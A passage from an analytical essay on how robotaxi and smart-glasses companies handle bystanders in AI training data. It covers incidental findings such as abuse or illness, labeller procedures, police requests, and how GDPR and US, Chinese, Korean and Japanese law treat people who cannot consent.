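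The cost of experts' time is a weaker argument for AI developers, because software can check millions of pictures cheaply. False alarms are a bigger problem for them than for UK Biobank, because the things they would be looking for are rarer, and the same test produces a larger share of false alarms when the problem is rare. Researchers interviewed for *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* disagreed about how much incidental findings matter. One likely reason is that some of them scanned young students, who are less likely to have serious problems, while others scanned the general population.

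Suppose a company checks ten million pictures taken in homes for signs of child abuse, and one in 50,000 shows such signs. Its model flags 90% of those pictures and 1% of the rest. A trained reviewer then checks every flagged picture, keeping 90% of the real cases and rejecting 95% of the false ones. These numbers are invented but fairly generous to the company.

| | Pictures that show abuse | Pictures that don't |
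|---|---|---|
| Checked | 200 | 9,999,800 |
| Flagged by the model | 180 | About 100,000 |
| Kept by the reviewer | 162 | About 5,000 |

About one in 557 of the model's alerts is real. Of those that remain after the reviewer's check, 3% are real. If each picture shows a different family, the company would report about 31 innocent families for every child it had reason to worry about. In the UK Biobank comparison, 12% of the findings from the full review were serious.

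If a better model wrongly flagged only one picture in 10,000, about 1,000 false alerts would reach the reviewer and 50 would remain after review, so 76% of the reports would be right. But the company would have to show that its model was this accurate on its own pictures, and for that it would need to know which pictures really showed abuse. Often it could find out only by having somebody investigate the families.

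A false report of child abuse can do lasting damage. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

Searching also burdens everyone whose recording shows nothing serious. UK Biobank's participants had agreed to be scanned, but here a company would be examining bystanders for signs of illness or crime when they had not even agreed to be recorded. Once a company has software that can find sick people in an archive of street footage, an insurer or a government could ask to use it.

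Developers generally shouldn't search training data for serious findings about strangers. A narrower search can be justified if it is part of what the device is for. A robotaxi has to detect a person lying in the road anyway, and it would be strange to programme it only to steer round them.

### Warning someone without knowing who she is

Safeguards that keep a stranger unidentified, such as blurring her face and deleting the original recording, may also prevent anyone from warning her if a labeller sees that she is in danger.

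Wolf and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't anonymize data just to avoid dealing with incidental findings, because participants might lose a medical benefit. That is a fair criticism of a hospital that deletes its patients' names for convenience. But a company that blurs bystanders' faces does it to protect them, and it never had their names. It would have to start identifying every bystander to be able to warn them all, and most would surely refuse that in exchange for a tiny chance of being warned about a suspicious mole.

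How serious the conflict is depends on what the rescuer needs to know. An ambulance crew needs to know where someone is, but doesn't need his name. If a robotaxi detects a man who has collapsed on the pavement, the company can give the emergency services the car's location without looking at his face. If somebody starts to choke behind a person who is using the assistant in their glasses, the glasses can tell the wearer. Both rescues are easy, but the robotaxi company would need a member of staff to check the live picture before calling an ambulance, or it might send crews to people sunbathing in the park. A false alarm from the glasses does little harm, since the wearer only has to turn round.

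These rescues work only while the emergency is happening. A labeller who sees the same man three weeks later can do nothing for him, because he has recovered, reached a hospital or died. If the company's cars drove past him without alerting anyone, it should still use the recording to find out why.

Illness is the hardest case, because a warning is useless unless it reaches the right person. Suppose the labeller has worked in a skin clinic and thinks the mole on the woman in the café looks like melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors can often cure if they catch it early. If she were a research participant, the finding could belong in Wolf and colleagues' first category once an expert had confirmed it. But an expert might not be able to judge the mole from one picture, and Meta could find her only by comparing her face with photographs of people whose names it knows. *A Systematic Review of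 the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* lists re-identifying people to contact them among the objections to returning findings, even though those people, unlike the woman, had joined a study.

Meta shouldn't run that search to identify the woman, even though she could die without it. If a company is allowed to identify a stranger whenever a labeller is worried about her health, it has to keep the means of identifying everybody, and most of the worries will be mistaken. The answer is different for a paid participant's flatmate who has signed a consent form, because the company knows how to reach him and the form can ask whether he would want to hear about a possible health problem.

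The wife in the Nairobi workers' story falls between these two cases. Meta could reach her through her husband's account, but that would reveal her health problem to him. A message asking her to contact the company wouldn't name the problem, but he would probably ask her what it was about.

### Child abuse

Wolf and colleagues deliberately left signs of physical abuse out of their framework. Such signs can be harder to confirm than a medical finding, and the law may require a report to the authorities. The usual tests for returning medical findings don't fit well either. Researchers return those findings to the participant, or to the guardian if the participant is a child, but telling a guardian who is hurting the child could put the child in more danger.

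If a labeller sees a man hitting a small boy in footage from Meta's glasses, the wearer could be the boy's mother, a neighbour or the man himself, caught in a mirror. Meta therefore shouldn't send a warning to the account. It should tell a child protection agency or, if the boy seems to be in immediate danger, the police. Either will need an address, which Meta may be able to get from the account without identifying the boy from his face.

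Acting on a serious finding requires some link between the picture and the account. Wolf and colleagues describe research data in which names are replaced by a code and an independent intermediary holds the key. A developer could copy this by giving labellers blurred pictures with a code, while a small separate team keeps the list of accounts. The team would look up an account only after a trained reviewer decided the danger was serious, and the system would record every lookup. The developer should delete the list on the same schedule as the original recordings, or it will become another archive that people want to search.

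The law requires some reports regardless of what the company prefers. Every US state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse, and some states require every adult to. In California, commercial photo processors must also report pictures of child sexual abuse that they come across at work. A labeller does a similar job, but one in Nairobi may not know which state or country a picture came from.

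Under US federal law, online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse images on their services must report them to a national clearinghouse. The law doesn't require them to search, and it doesn't cover a picture of a man hitting a child. According to *Incidental findings on brain imaging and blood tests*, UK researchers had no legal duty to tell participants about incidental medical findings when it was published.

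Where no law settles the matter, a developer has to set its own threshold. Clear violence against a child should be enough for a report, but a bruised knee shouldn't be, because children often fall over. In less clear cases, the reviewer could look at other pictures from the same minute, which might show whether the child had just fallen off a bicycle. Going back through months of the family's pictures would be an investigation, which is a job for the authorities.

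### Apparent crimes

A labeller who sees somebody break a car window in robotaxi footage may be watching a thief or a man who has locked his keys in his own car. Either way, the window is already broken by the time the labeller sees the footage, and nobody needs rescuing.

The framework for incidental findings doesn't support reporting the suspected thief. Researchers tell a participant about a tumour for her own good, whereas a report to the police would use a recording of a bystander against him. The owner of the car would benefit, and a company could reasonably help her if she asked. But if the company reported every apparent offence without being asked, its labellers would be doing police work, and the food vendor without a permit would be among the first people they reported.

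A better rule is to report danger that somebody can still prevent and otherwise wait to be asked. If a recording showed a man explaining how he planned to shoot his colleagues on Monday, the company should report him, because a warning could prevent the shooting. The company should also be allowed to report a past killing or rape, because the person who did it may do it again. It shouldn't volunteer footage of shoplifting, drug use or illegal vending.

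### When the police ask

Police can become interested in a robotaxi company's footage even if the company doesn't volunteer anything. *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026), an article about the data that vehicles collect on the people around them, cites an April 2025 report by 404 Media that the Los Angeles police had published crime footage they got from a Waymo robotaxi.

A developer has good reason to hand over some footage. If a driver knocks down a cyclist and speeds off, a robotaxi's footage may be the only record of it. The cyclist didn't consent to being recorded either, but would presumably want the police to have the footage. Footage can also clear a suspect by showing that they were across town at the time.

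Broad police requests are the danger. In 2020, a man in Florida learned that the police wanted his Google data because he had cycled past a house three times on the day of a burglary. They had a warrant for information about every device near the house, and his fitness app had recorded his ride. He had done nothing wrong, but he had to hire a lawyer before they dropped their interest in him. A request for footage of everyone who passed a house could do the same to any pedestrian, including those who leave their phones at home. Blurring doesn't hide groups, so the police could also use blurred footage to find protesters or street vendors and send officers to them.

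A robotaxi company could ask for a warrant or court order that names an incident, a place and a short period, and challenge requests that don't. It could blur everyone irrelevant to the investigation before handing over the clip, and publish how many requests it received and how many it refused. In an emergency, such as a child's kidnapping, the company should be allowed to respond first and have a lawyer check the request within a day.

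Such policies work only while the company follows them, and a court can overrule them. Deletion is more reliable, because nobody can force the company to hand over footage it no longer has. If it deletes its unblurred originals within a day, the police will sometimes ask too late and a guilty driver will escape. They could make this less common by promptly asking the company to preserve ten minutes of footage from one junction while they apply for a warrant. Keeping months of footage from every street would help them more, but it would also make every pedestrian a potential suspect.

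### What labellers need before they start

UK Biobank gave its radiographers a list of findings that might be serious, with examples of findings that weren't. It told them neither to look for problems nor to avoid looking. Its legal advice suggested that a radiographer's duty was to report what a reasonably competent radiographer could see, not everything a doctor could.

This would suit labellers well. Their list might include a person who seems unconscious, a child being hit, a weapon pointed at somebody and a threat of suicide. It might also give examples of what not to report, such as children's ordinary bruises and actors on a film set. Labellers need a button that sends a picture to someone who can act on it, as well as one that removes it from the training set, because deleting a picture of violence protects the victim's privacy but doesn't stop the violence.

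The person labellers report to should be able to respond within minutes and should have access to a doctor and a child protection specialist. Labellers shouldn't try to trace or contact the people in a recording, even to help them. A labeller who posts a blurred screenshot online to ask whether anyone recognises the kitchen could put the victim in more danger.

The company also has to make flagging safe for the labellers. Their confidentiality agreements should say that they may report danger to the review team and, where the law requires it, to the authorities. Labellers paid by the picture should earn their usual rate for the time they spend on a difficult one. Nobody should lose work for raising a false alarm in good faith, or for missing something serious when they had been told to look for something else, such as chairs.

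Labellers will also want to know what happened next. The reviewer can tell them, without naming the family, that an agency has the report, which would be kinder than leaving them to wonder about the child. If the reviewer decides that nothing was wrong, for example because a boy had only fallen off his bicycle, the company should delete both the alert and the picture so that the family doesn't stay on a list of suspects.

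## What does the law require for people who are not users?

Most of the protections described so far would be voluntary for a private company, but data protection law is compulsory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone the data could identify, so on paper the woman in the café has rights over the picture even though she has never dealt with Meta. American law gives her much less protection. China and South Korea have rules for filming people when asking for their consent is impractical, and Japan's regulator has proposed some.

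### Who answers to the woman in the café

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. According to the European regulators' *Statement on Smart glasses* (EDPB, 13 October 2026), a wearer is exempt from the GDPR while he uses the glasses for purely personal or household purposes, such as sending a photo to a friend or translating something in a private context. He loses the exemption if he posts the photo on a public account or wears the glasses for work.

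The man translating a menu may be exempt, but a café isn't obviously a private context. The regulators want the exemption read narrowly, and they cite a 2014 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice denied it to a homeowner whose security camera also covered the street.

Meta can't use his exemption in either case. The regulators say that the company behind an AI assistant may itself be a controller when it analyses an image with other people in it to answer the wearer. The man in the café decided to translate a menu, but Meta decided to keep the picture, show it to labellers and train on it, so Meta owes the woman the duties that come with those decisions. Companies in this position "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet those duties. Meta therefore still has them even though the question-and-answer sheet for shop staff makes the man responsible for getting her consent.

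Training is also a new purpose, since the man only wanted a translation. In its announcement of the statement, the EDPB says companies must make sure any new use is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a September 2026 report that people wearing cameras are rarely allowed to record anyone outside their close family and friends, as Reuter (2026) explains in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*. People who don't know about the camera can't give informed consent, and the wearer would have another legal ground only in unusual situations. The authority doesn't think the recording light is enough, and says wearers would also have to show a pictogram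 or speak to the people around them.

If Hamburg is right, the woman could complain about the man as well as about Meta. That might make wearers more careful, but they don't control what Meta does with the pictures.

Neither document has forced Meta to change anything. The European statement is preliminary, binds no particular company and names no manufacturer (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). Hamburg published a report rather than an order. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority normally leads any GDPR case against it.

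### The three-step test for training without consent

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. For bystanders, the regulators have largely ruled out one of these, consent. According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), they say that a company with no relationship to non-users would struggle to get valid consent from them, and that consent given after the recording wouldn't count. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) reports that the regulators also think consent will likely be unavailable for pictures that developers collect from websites.

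That leaves legitimate interests, the ground that permits a company to use data without consent when it has a necessary interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. In December 2024, the European regulators explained how this applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* notes that legitimate interests can in general justify developing a model. But they aren't a default, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* stresses, and the company has to pass a test with three steps:

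- It must identify a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly stated and real.
- It must show that using the data is necessary for that interest, so that no less intrusive method would do.
- It must show that the interests and rights of the people in the data don't override its own.

Both of our developers can pass the first step, because a commercial interest can be legitimate. "Detecting pedestrians" also describes an interest clearly enough, but "improving our products" is probably too vague, and the same vagueness makes it a poor basis for broad consent.

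The second step is harder to meet, because a robotaxi company can blur the faces and Meta can crop the woman out. A company that wants to predict where a pedestrian will walk has a better argument, at least for keeping data on which way the pedestrian's head is turned.

Even if the data are necessary, the company has to weigh its interest against the bystander's, including what she could reasonably expect. The regulators think the glasses will usually fail this test. SmarterArticles quotes them as saying that AI training, "which bystanders wouldn't expect", would be particularly difficult to justify, especially if bystanders don't know about the recording. Hamburg similarly found that Meta regularly lacks a legal ground for training its AI on the recordings.

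Robotaxis should do better on this test because pedestrians can see the sensors and, in a city full of these cars, may come to expect the company to learn from what the sensors record. But, as with Nissenbaum's theory, the test becomes easier to pass as people get used to the practice, even if they still have no way to refuse.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and several other subjects, and a company needs more than a legitimate interest to use it. According to guidelines on video that the regulators adopted in 2020, footage of somebody in a wheelchair doesn't automatically count as health data, but it does if the company uses it to infer something about the person's health. A robotaxi company can therefore train its cars to avoid wheelchairs without meeting the stricter rules, but it would have to meet them if it mapped where particular wheelchair users go.

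Courts may be more lenient than the regulators. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. Meta had announced the training, and people with accounts could object or make their posts private. Those measures don't help the woman in the café. But the posts also contain pictures of people who never had an account, and the court still allowed the training. Meta's lawyers would presumably cite this in a case about the glasses, though using a picture that somebody chose to publish is easier to defend than using one the wearer didn't know Meta had kept.

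### Does each person have to be told?

The GDPR requires a company to tell people how it uses their data. If it collects the data directly from them, it must tell them at the time (Article 13). If it gets the data from somewhere else, it normally has up to a month (Article 14). Only Article 14 makes an exception when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company relying on that exception must protect people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

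This exception may not apply to cameras, although it looks ideal for a developer with millions of pictures of strangers. Ticket inspectors in Stockholm wore body cameras, and the transport company argued that it hadn't collected the footage from the passengers in the legal sense. In December 2025, the Court of Justice disagreed. The court held that a person in front of a camera is the source of the data, even if she just stands there, so the company has to inform her straight away. The company can put the most important points on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find.

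A robotaxi company is in nearly the same position as the transport company, because it owns the cameras and decides where they go. A notice on the car and a detailed page online would probably satisfy the rule.

Meta could argue that the man took the picture and the company only received a copy, in which case the exception would apply again. That argument is weak when the glasses take a picture for the assistant, because Meta's software immediately sends it to the company's servers and never puts it in his gallery. Even if Meta won, it would have to find another way to protect the stranger. The regulators don't think a privacy notice would be enough, since the company has no relationship with her and cannot contact her.

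Meta doesn't have to find out who she is in order to inform her, because under Article 11 of the GDPR a company needn't identify people just to comply with the regulation. People who ask for their data can help the company find the recording by supplying details such as a junction and a time.

### When the model itself contains personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers would like their trained models to count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the regulators refused to assume that they do. According to slides from the EDPB (2025), it must be very unlikely both that anyone could directly extract the personal data used to create the model and that anyone could obtain such data by querying it. Euronews (2024) reports that the likelihood of identifying people has to be "insignificant". The assessment covers any means that the developer or anyone else could reasonably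 be expected to use, including someone who obtains a leaked copy.

A pedestrian detector probably would not count as personal data, because it outputs boxes around people and needs little information about anyone's face. It is harder to show that a general assistant that generates pictures is not personal data, because it might have memorised what somebody who lives with a wearer of the glasses looks like. If the model reproduces a picture of even one person, that could be enough to make the whole model personal data. A developer therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to limit how many pictures it takes from each pair of glasses.

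The test also affects what happens after unlawful training. If the model still contains personal data, the regulators say that authorities can consider the unlawful training when they judge the model's later use, and can order a company to delete the dataset or even the model. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its use, however the developer got the data. This gives companies a good reason to prevent memorisation, but it also means that a company could train unlawfully on data from millions of people, pay a fine and keep the model.

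That result may be tolerable for most bystanders, since a model that reveals nothing about them does them little harm, but it is a poor one for anyone who objects to helping build the model at all.

### Reform and lawsuits in Europe

The EU may soon make it easier to train without consent. The European Commission's proposed "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws, would explicitly name legitimate interests as a ground for AI training and, in return, give people an unconditional right to object. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position in October 2026. Soares reports that this position keeps legitimate interests as a ground but removes the unconditional right. Objections would fall under the GDPR's existing Article 21, which requires a person to give reasons relating to her own situation and lets the company continue if it shows compelling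 grounds that override her interests.

The Parliament still has to agree to any final text. Even the Council's version wouldn't automatically allow all training, because a company would still have to weigh its interest against other people's. The change matters most to someone who knows that a company holds recordings of her, since the woman in the café would almost certainly never have used the right she would lose. A pedestrian who writes to a robotaxi company because she dislikes appearing in its data could end up arguing about whether that reason is good enough.

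A Dutch court may decide sooner. On 26 November 2026, several groups, including Offlimits and the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses. They also want changes to glasses people already own and a bar on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

The request about training is unusual because it would protect bystanders without requiring them to do anything. Meta could comply by excluding from training every picture that glasses took in the Netherlands, provided it knew roughly where each one was taken. It wouldn't have to recognise anyone, as it would with a registry of people who have opted out.

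The German cases are mostly about the device. In August, HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, arguing that selling a working camera that looks like ordinary glasses is a crime in Germany (*Big Brother is watching*, 2026). The Federal Network Agency used the same ban on disguised recording devices in 2017 to stop sales of Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone, but it hasn't used it against the glasses. In November, the federation of German consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

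A sales ban would stop new glasses from sending pictures to Meta, but it would not affect the pictures Meta already has, and it would take the assistant away from blind customers too. The Dutch request to bar training is narrower and would leave the assistant working.

### Robotaxis and the "rights cliff"

The pedestrian's legal problem differs from the woman's because some laws encourage car companies to keep data about the pedestrian. In *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*, the law professor David Sella-Villa says that a third-party privacy problem exists when a company can collect and keep personal data about third parties, and legal standards encourage or require it to use those data further. In Europe, regulators want evidence that vehicle safety systems work, and product liability law gives manufacturers a reason to keep studying how their cars perform on the road.

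He sorts people by their relationship with the company. A first party deals with it directly, as a driver does. A second party has a relationship with the first party, as a passenger does, and can at least complain to the driver. A third party has no relationship with either. Under this scheme, the wife in the Nairobi workers' story is a second party, because she could have asked her husband to put the glasses away if she had known they were recording.

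The glasses case fits his definition less well, though he mentions wearable devices as another possible example. Meta's position is weaker because no law encourages it to keep a picture of a menu, so it can't say that a safety regulator expects it to.

Sella-Villa concludes that pedestrians face a "privacy rights cliff" under the GDPR. They have the right to be informed and to see their data, but they lose most of the rights that would let them act on what they find. They can't object if the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation, perform a contract or protect somebody's life. They can't have the data erased if the company needs it to satisfy regulators or defend itself in court.

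This is convincing for a recording of a crash, which a company may well have to keep, but it seems too pessimistic about ordinary training footage. No safety rule obliges a robotaxi company to keep a recognisable face from an uneventful drive, and the company would probably have to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on that footage. Pedestrians can object to that use and, if they succeed, have the footage erased. A company that calls all its footage "safety data" should have to identify the legal obligation that requires it to keep each recording.

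Companies often share vehicle data in a form that doesn't count as personal, so the GDPR doesn't limit its sale or reuse. The recipient may still be able to identify people by combining many recordings or adding other data. The GDPR then applies again, but by then the pedestrians who were recorded have no idea who holds the recordings.

Sella-Villa finds that the EU's AI Act gives pedestrians no new rights, although it treats safety systems in vehicles as high-risk and requires providers of high-risk AI to consider people's fundamental rights. The Act's detailed requirements also don't apply directly to cars. The Commission has to add them to the vehicle rules through "delegated acts", a kind of secondary legislation, which he sees as the best remaining chance to protect pedestrians. These acts could require manufacturers to blur faces or delete footage after a set time, which would protect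 even those who never learn that they have rights.

The Act does even less about the glasses. It requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The woman might learn from the summary that Meta uses pictures from glasses, but not whether she appears in any of them.

### Faces and conversations in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and people may usually photograph whatever they can see from a public place. A person can sue over an intrusion into her private life only if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive. The wife would have a strong claim if she found out about the video, but the woman in the café would probably have none.

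Laws on biometric data go further. Illinois requires a company to get written permission before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue violators for at least $1,000. The law doesn't cover ordinary photographs. *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms*, which a federal appeals court decided in June 2024, is the best test of whether the law protects non-users.

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software detected faces in new photos to suggest whom the uploader might tag. For each face, it computed a string of numbers called a face signature and compared it with stored templates of users who had the feature switched on. Zellmer had no template, so the software found no match and discarded the signature.

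The trial judge had ruled for Meta partly because the judge thought it would be unreasonable to make the company get permission from every stranger in every photo. The appeals court didn't accept that reason, since the Illinois law protects everybody whose biometric data a company collects, and the court saw no exception for people who are hard to ask. But Zellmer still lost, because the evidence showed that a face signature couldn't identify him and so wasn't biometric data under the law.

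Facebook's users had done much better. The company had kept templates of their faces and paid $650 million to settle their claims. The difference makes some sense, since a number that exists for a fraction of a second is much less dangerous than a permanent template. It also means that the Illinois law offers little protection against ordinary training, because a company that trains on the picture from the café without measuring the woman's face hasn't collected her biometric data.

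Texas's biometric law, by contrast, has since January 2026 exempted the use of biometric data to develop and train AI, unless somebody uses the system to identify a particular person. This resembles the distinction between training and later inference. But the exemption doesn't require companies to protect people whose recordings they keep or show to labellers.

California's privacy law covers residents whether or not they are customers, and lets them ask a large company to delete information it collected "from" them. It isn't clear that this includes a picture taken by somebody else's glasses. The reasoning in the Stockholm case would help a bystander, since the Court of Justice treated the person in front of the camera as the source of the information. She would still have to prove which pictures showed her.

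The law protects sound more strongly than pictures. Federal law lets one participant in a conversation record it, but California and about a dozen other states require everybody's consent, at least for confidential conversations. In November 2025, a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a group of hospitals and clinics in San Diego. According to the complaint, a doctor used an AI scribe to record his appointment without asking. Saucedo says he found out from his medical notes, which falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

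Saucedo was the patient, so he isn't quite a bystander. But the California law protects everyone in the conversation, including a wife who describes her husband's symptoms. An automatically generated sentence saying the patient consented wouldn't cover her, even if it were accurate. A clinic can solve this easily by having the doctor ask everyone in the room for consent before switching the scribe on.

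Liability can also depend on whether the company behind the software is able to train on a conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called several companies' customer service lines sued Google because its software had listened to their calls. Google said it was only a tool of the companies they had called. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case continue because the callers had plausibly claimed that Google was *able* to use the calls to improve its own AI models. Other judges have required evidence that a company actually did so. If the *Ambriz* view prevails, developers that want to avoid such claims will have to make training on the calls technically impossible, not just promise not to do it.

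These laws are hard to apply to the café. California's recording law excludes conversations that people should expect others to overhear, which may include much of what people say at lunch. But a court might treat a quiet remark differently if the microphones in a pair of glasses picked it up and nobody at the next table could have heard it.

The class action against Meta began as a consumer dispute. GDPR Local's *Smart Glasses and GDPR* reports that the complaint accuses the company of advertising its glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending video to contractors for review and AI training. That claim fits people who bought the glasses because of the advertising. In September the plaintiffs added a class of bystanders, who need a different kind of claim, such as unlawful recording or intrusion, because they bought nothing. They will also be harder to find than customers, whom Meta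 can identify from sales records, because Meta has no list of bystanders and most of them don't know they belong to the class.

The court case could at least force Meta to disclose how it selects pictures for training. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey have asked for some of the same information by letter, but Meta isn't legally required to answer and can reply vaguely or not at all.

### Rules for people nobody can ask

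In 2021, five Chinese government bodies jointly issued the *Several Provisions on the Management of Automobile Data Security*, which took effect that October. The rules let a company record people outside a car without their consent if it can't get consent and needs the recordings for driving safety. The company must anonymise the recordings before they leave the car. It can do this by deleting images that would identify someone or by altering parts of them, such as faces.

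The provisions also encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle. They classify video of the vehicle's surroundings that shows faces or number plates as "important data", which companies must normally store in China and report on every year. This classification is meant to protect national security at least as much as pedestrians' privacy.

This is close to the waiver that an ethics committee might give a robotaxi company, but stricter, because nobody outside the car should see the originals. That makes the blurring harder. At three seconds per frame, Buettner and colleagues' tool would take five hours to process ten minutes of video from a camera that saves ten frames a second. A car could do this overnight for one camera, but a company with a dozen cameras on each car would probably choose a faster tool that misses more faces.

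The rule also relies too much on altering faces. A company could follow the examples in the provisions and still track a pedestrian by her body and clothes.

South Korea regulates many more devices. In September 2023, it added rules on mobile cameras, including wearable cameras and those on vehicles, robots and drones, to its Personal Information Protection Act. A business may film people in public if it has an ordinary legal ground, such as consent. It may also film if it clearly indicates that it is filming and the people don't refuse, as long as the filming stays within reasonable limits and doesn't unfairly infringe their rights. It can give notice with a light, a sound or a sign. The law forbids filming inside places such as toilets, saunas and changing rooms, except in emergencies.

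This is a form of passive consent, which works only if people notice the camera and know how to object. A delivery robot moving at walking pace gives them a reasonable chance to do so, but a robotaxi doesn't. The man in the café isn't covered, because he isn't filming for business. Meta is a business, but it would probably say that he operates the camera. The European approach avoids this problem because it depends on who decides what happens to the picture.

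Permission to film also doesn't automatically allow a company to train AI on the footage. Korean developers normally have to remove identifying details first, but the privacy regulator has let some developers of delivery robots and self-driving vehicles train on unblurred footage under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets companies test things the ordinary rules would prevent. Among other conditions, they must keep the footage in a separate, secure environment and not use it to identify anyone. The regulator decides on each project individually, as an ethics committee does when considering a waiver.

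Japan relies less on consent. Under its Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a company can collect most personal data without consent if it tells people, or announces publicly, what it will use the data for. It needs consent to collect sensitive data, to use data for an unrelated purpose, or, in most cases, to give data to another company. So a robotaxi company that has announced it will train pedestrian detectors on its footage generally doesn't need consent from the pedestrians it films.

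In January 2026, the Japanese regulator published a plan to loosen these rules for AI and tighten them for facial recognition. Companies could share personal data without consent if the recipient used the data only to produce statistics, which would include some AI development. They would have to publish certain details about the arrangement. A company that uses facial features to recognise people would have to publicise this, and people could demand that it stop without showing that it had broken the law.

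The plan sensibly separates learning general patterns from recognising a particular person. A pedestrian has much less to fear from a system that detects people than from one that identifies her by name. But this distinction would not help the food vendors, because a map of food trucks also counts as a general pattern.

### Consent, waiver or neither

Most of these laws resemble an idea from research ethics, though none was designed around such ideas. The table compares how the laws treat a bystander whose recording a company wants to use for training.

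| Approach | Closest to | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, legitimate interests | Waiver | The company decides first, and a regulator or court may check later |
| GDPR with the Council's changes | Waiver | The same, with training named as a possible interest |
| EU AI Act | Neither | Providers have duties, but bystanders get no say |
| Illinois biometric law | Consent | Covers face scans and voiceprints, but not ordinary pictures |
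| California recording law | Consent | Covers confidential conversations |
| Other US law on pictures taken in public | Neither | Recording is usually lawful, so there is nothing to waive |
| China's vehicle provisions | Waiver | Applies to every company, with no review of each project |
| South Korea's mobile camera rules | Passive consent | Covers filming, and training needs its own justification |
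| South Korea's sandbox | Waiver | A government regulator decides, not an ethics committee |
| Japan's planned reform | Neither | Permits a category of use, with a right to stop face recognition |

The European test requires nearly the same things as the Common Rule's conditions for a waiver, but the company itself decides whether it has met them. If a product team decides that its interest in better translations outweighs a stranger's interest in her own picture, it can start training the same day, and an authority may not review the decision for years. By then, the company may be able to argue that the finished model is anonymous.

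China's fixed rule leaves less room for this, because a company doesn't have to judge what pedestrians expect and an inspector can check whether footage has left the car with faces unblurred. A fixed rule works well when everyone is doing roughly the same thing, as robotaxi companies are. One for a general assistant would be harder to write, because removing every face would also prevent the assistant from learning to tell a blind man whether the waiter is looking at him.

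Korea's sandbox deals better with such exceptions. Meta could apply to use a limited number of unaltered faces for that one ability, explain why paid volunteers wouldn't be enough, and accept conditions on who sees the pictures. The regulator could refuse. The sandbox is the only one of these approaches that requires someone outside the company to agree before training starts.
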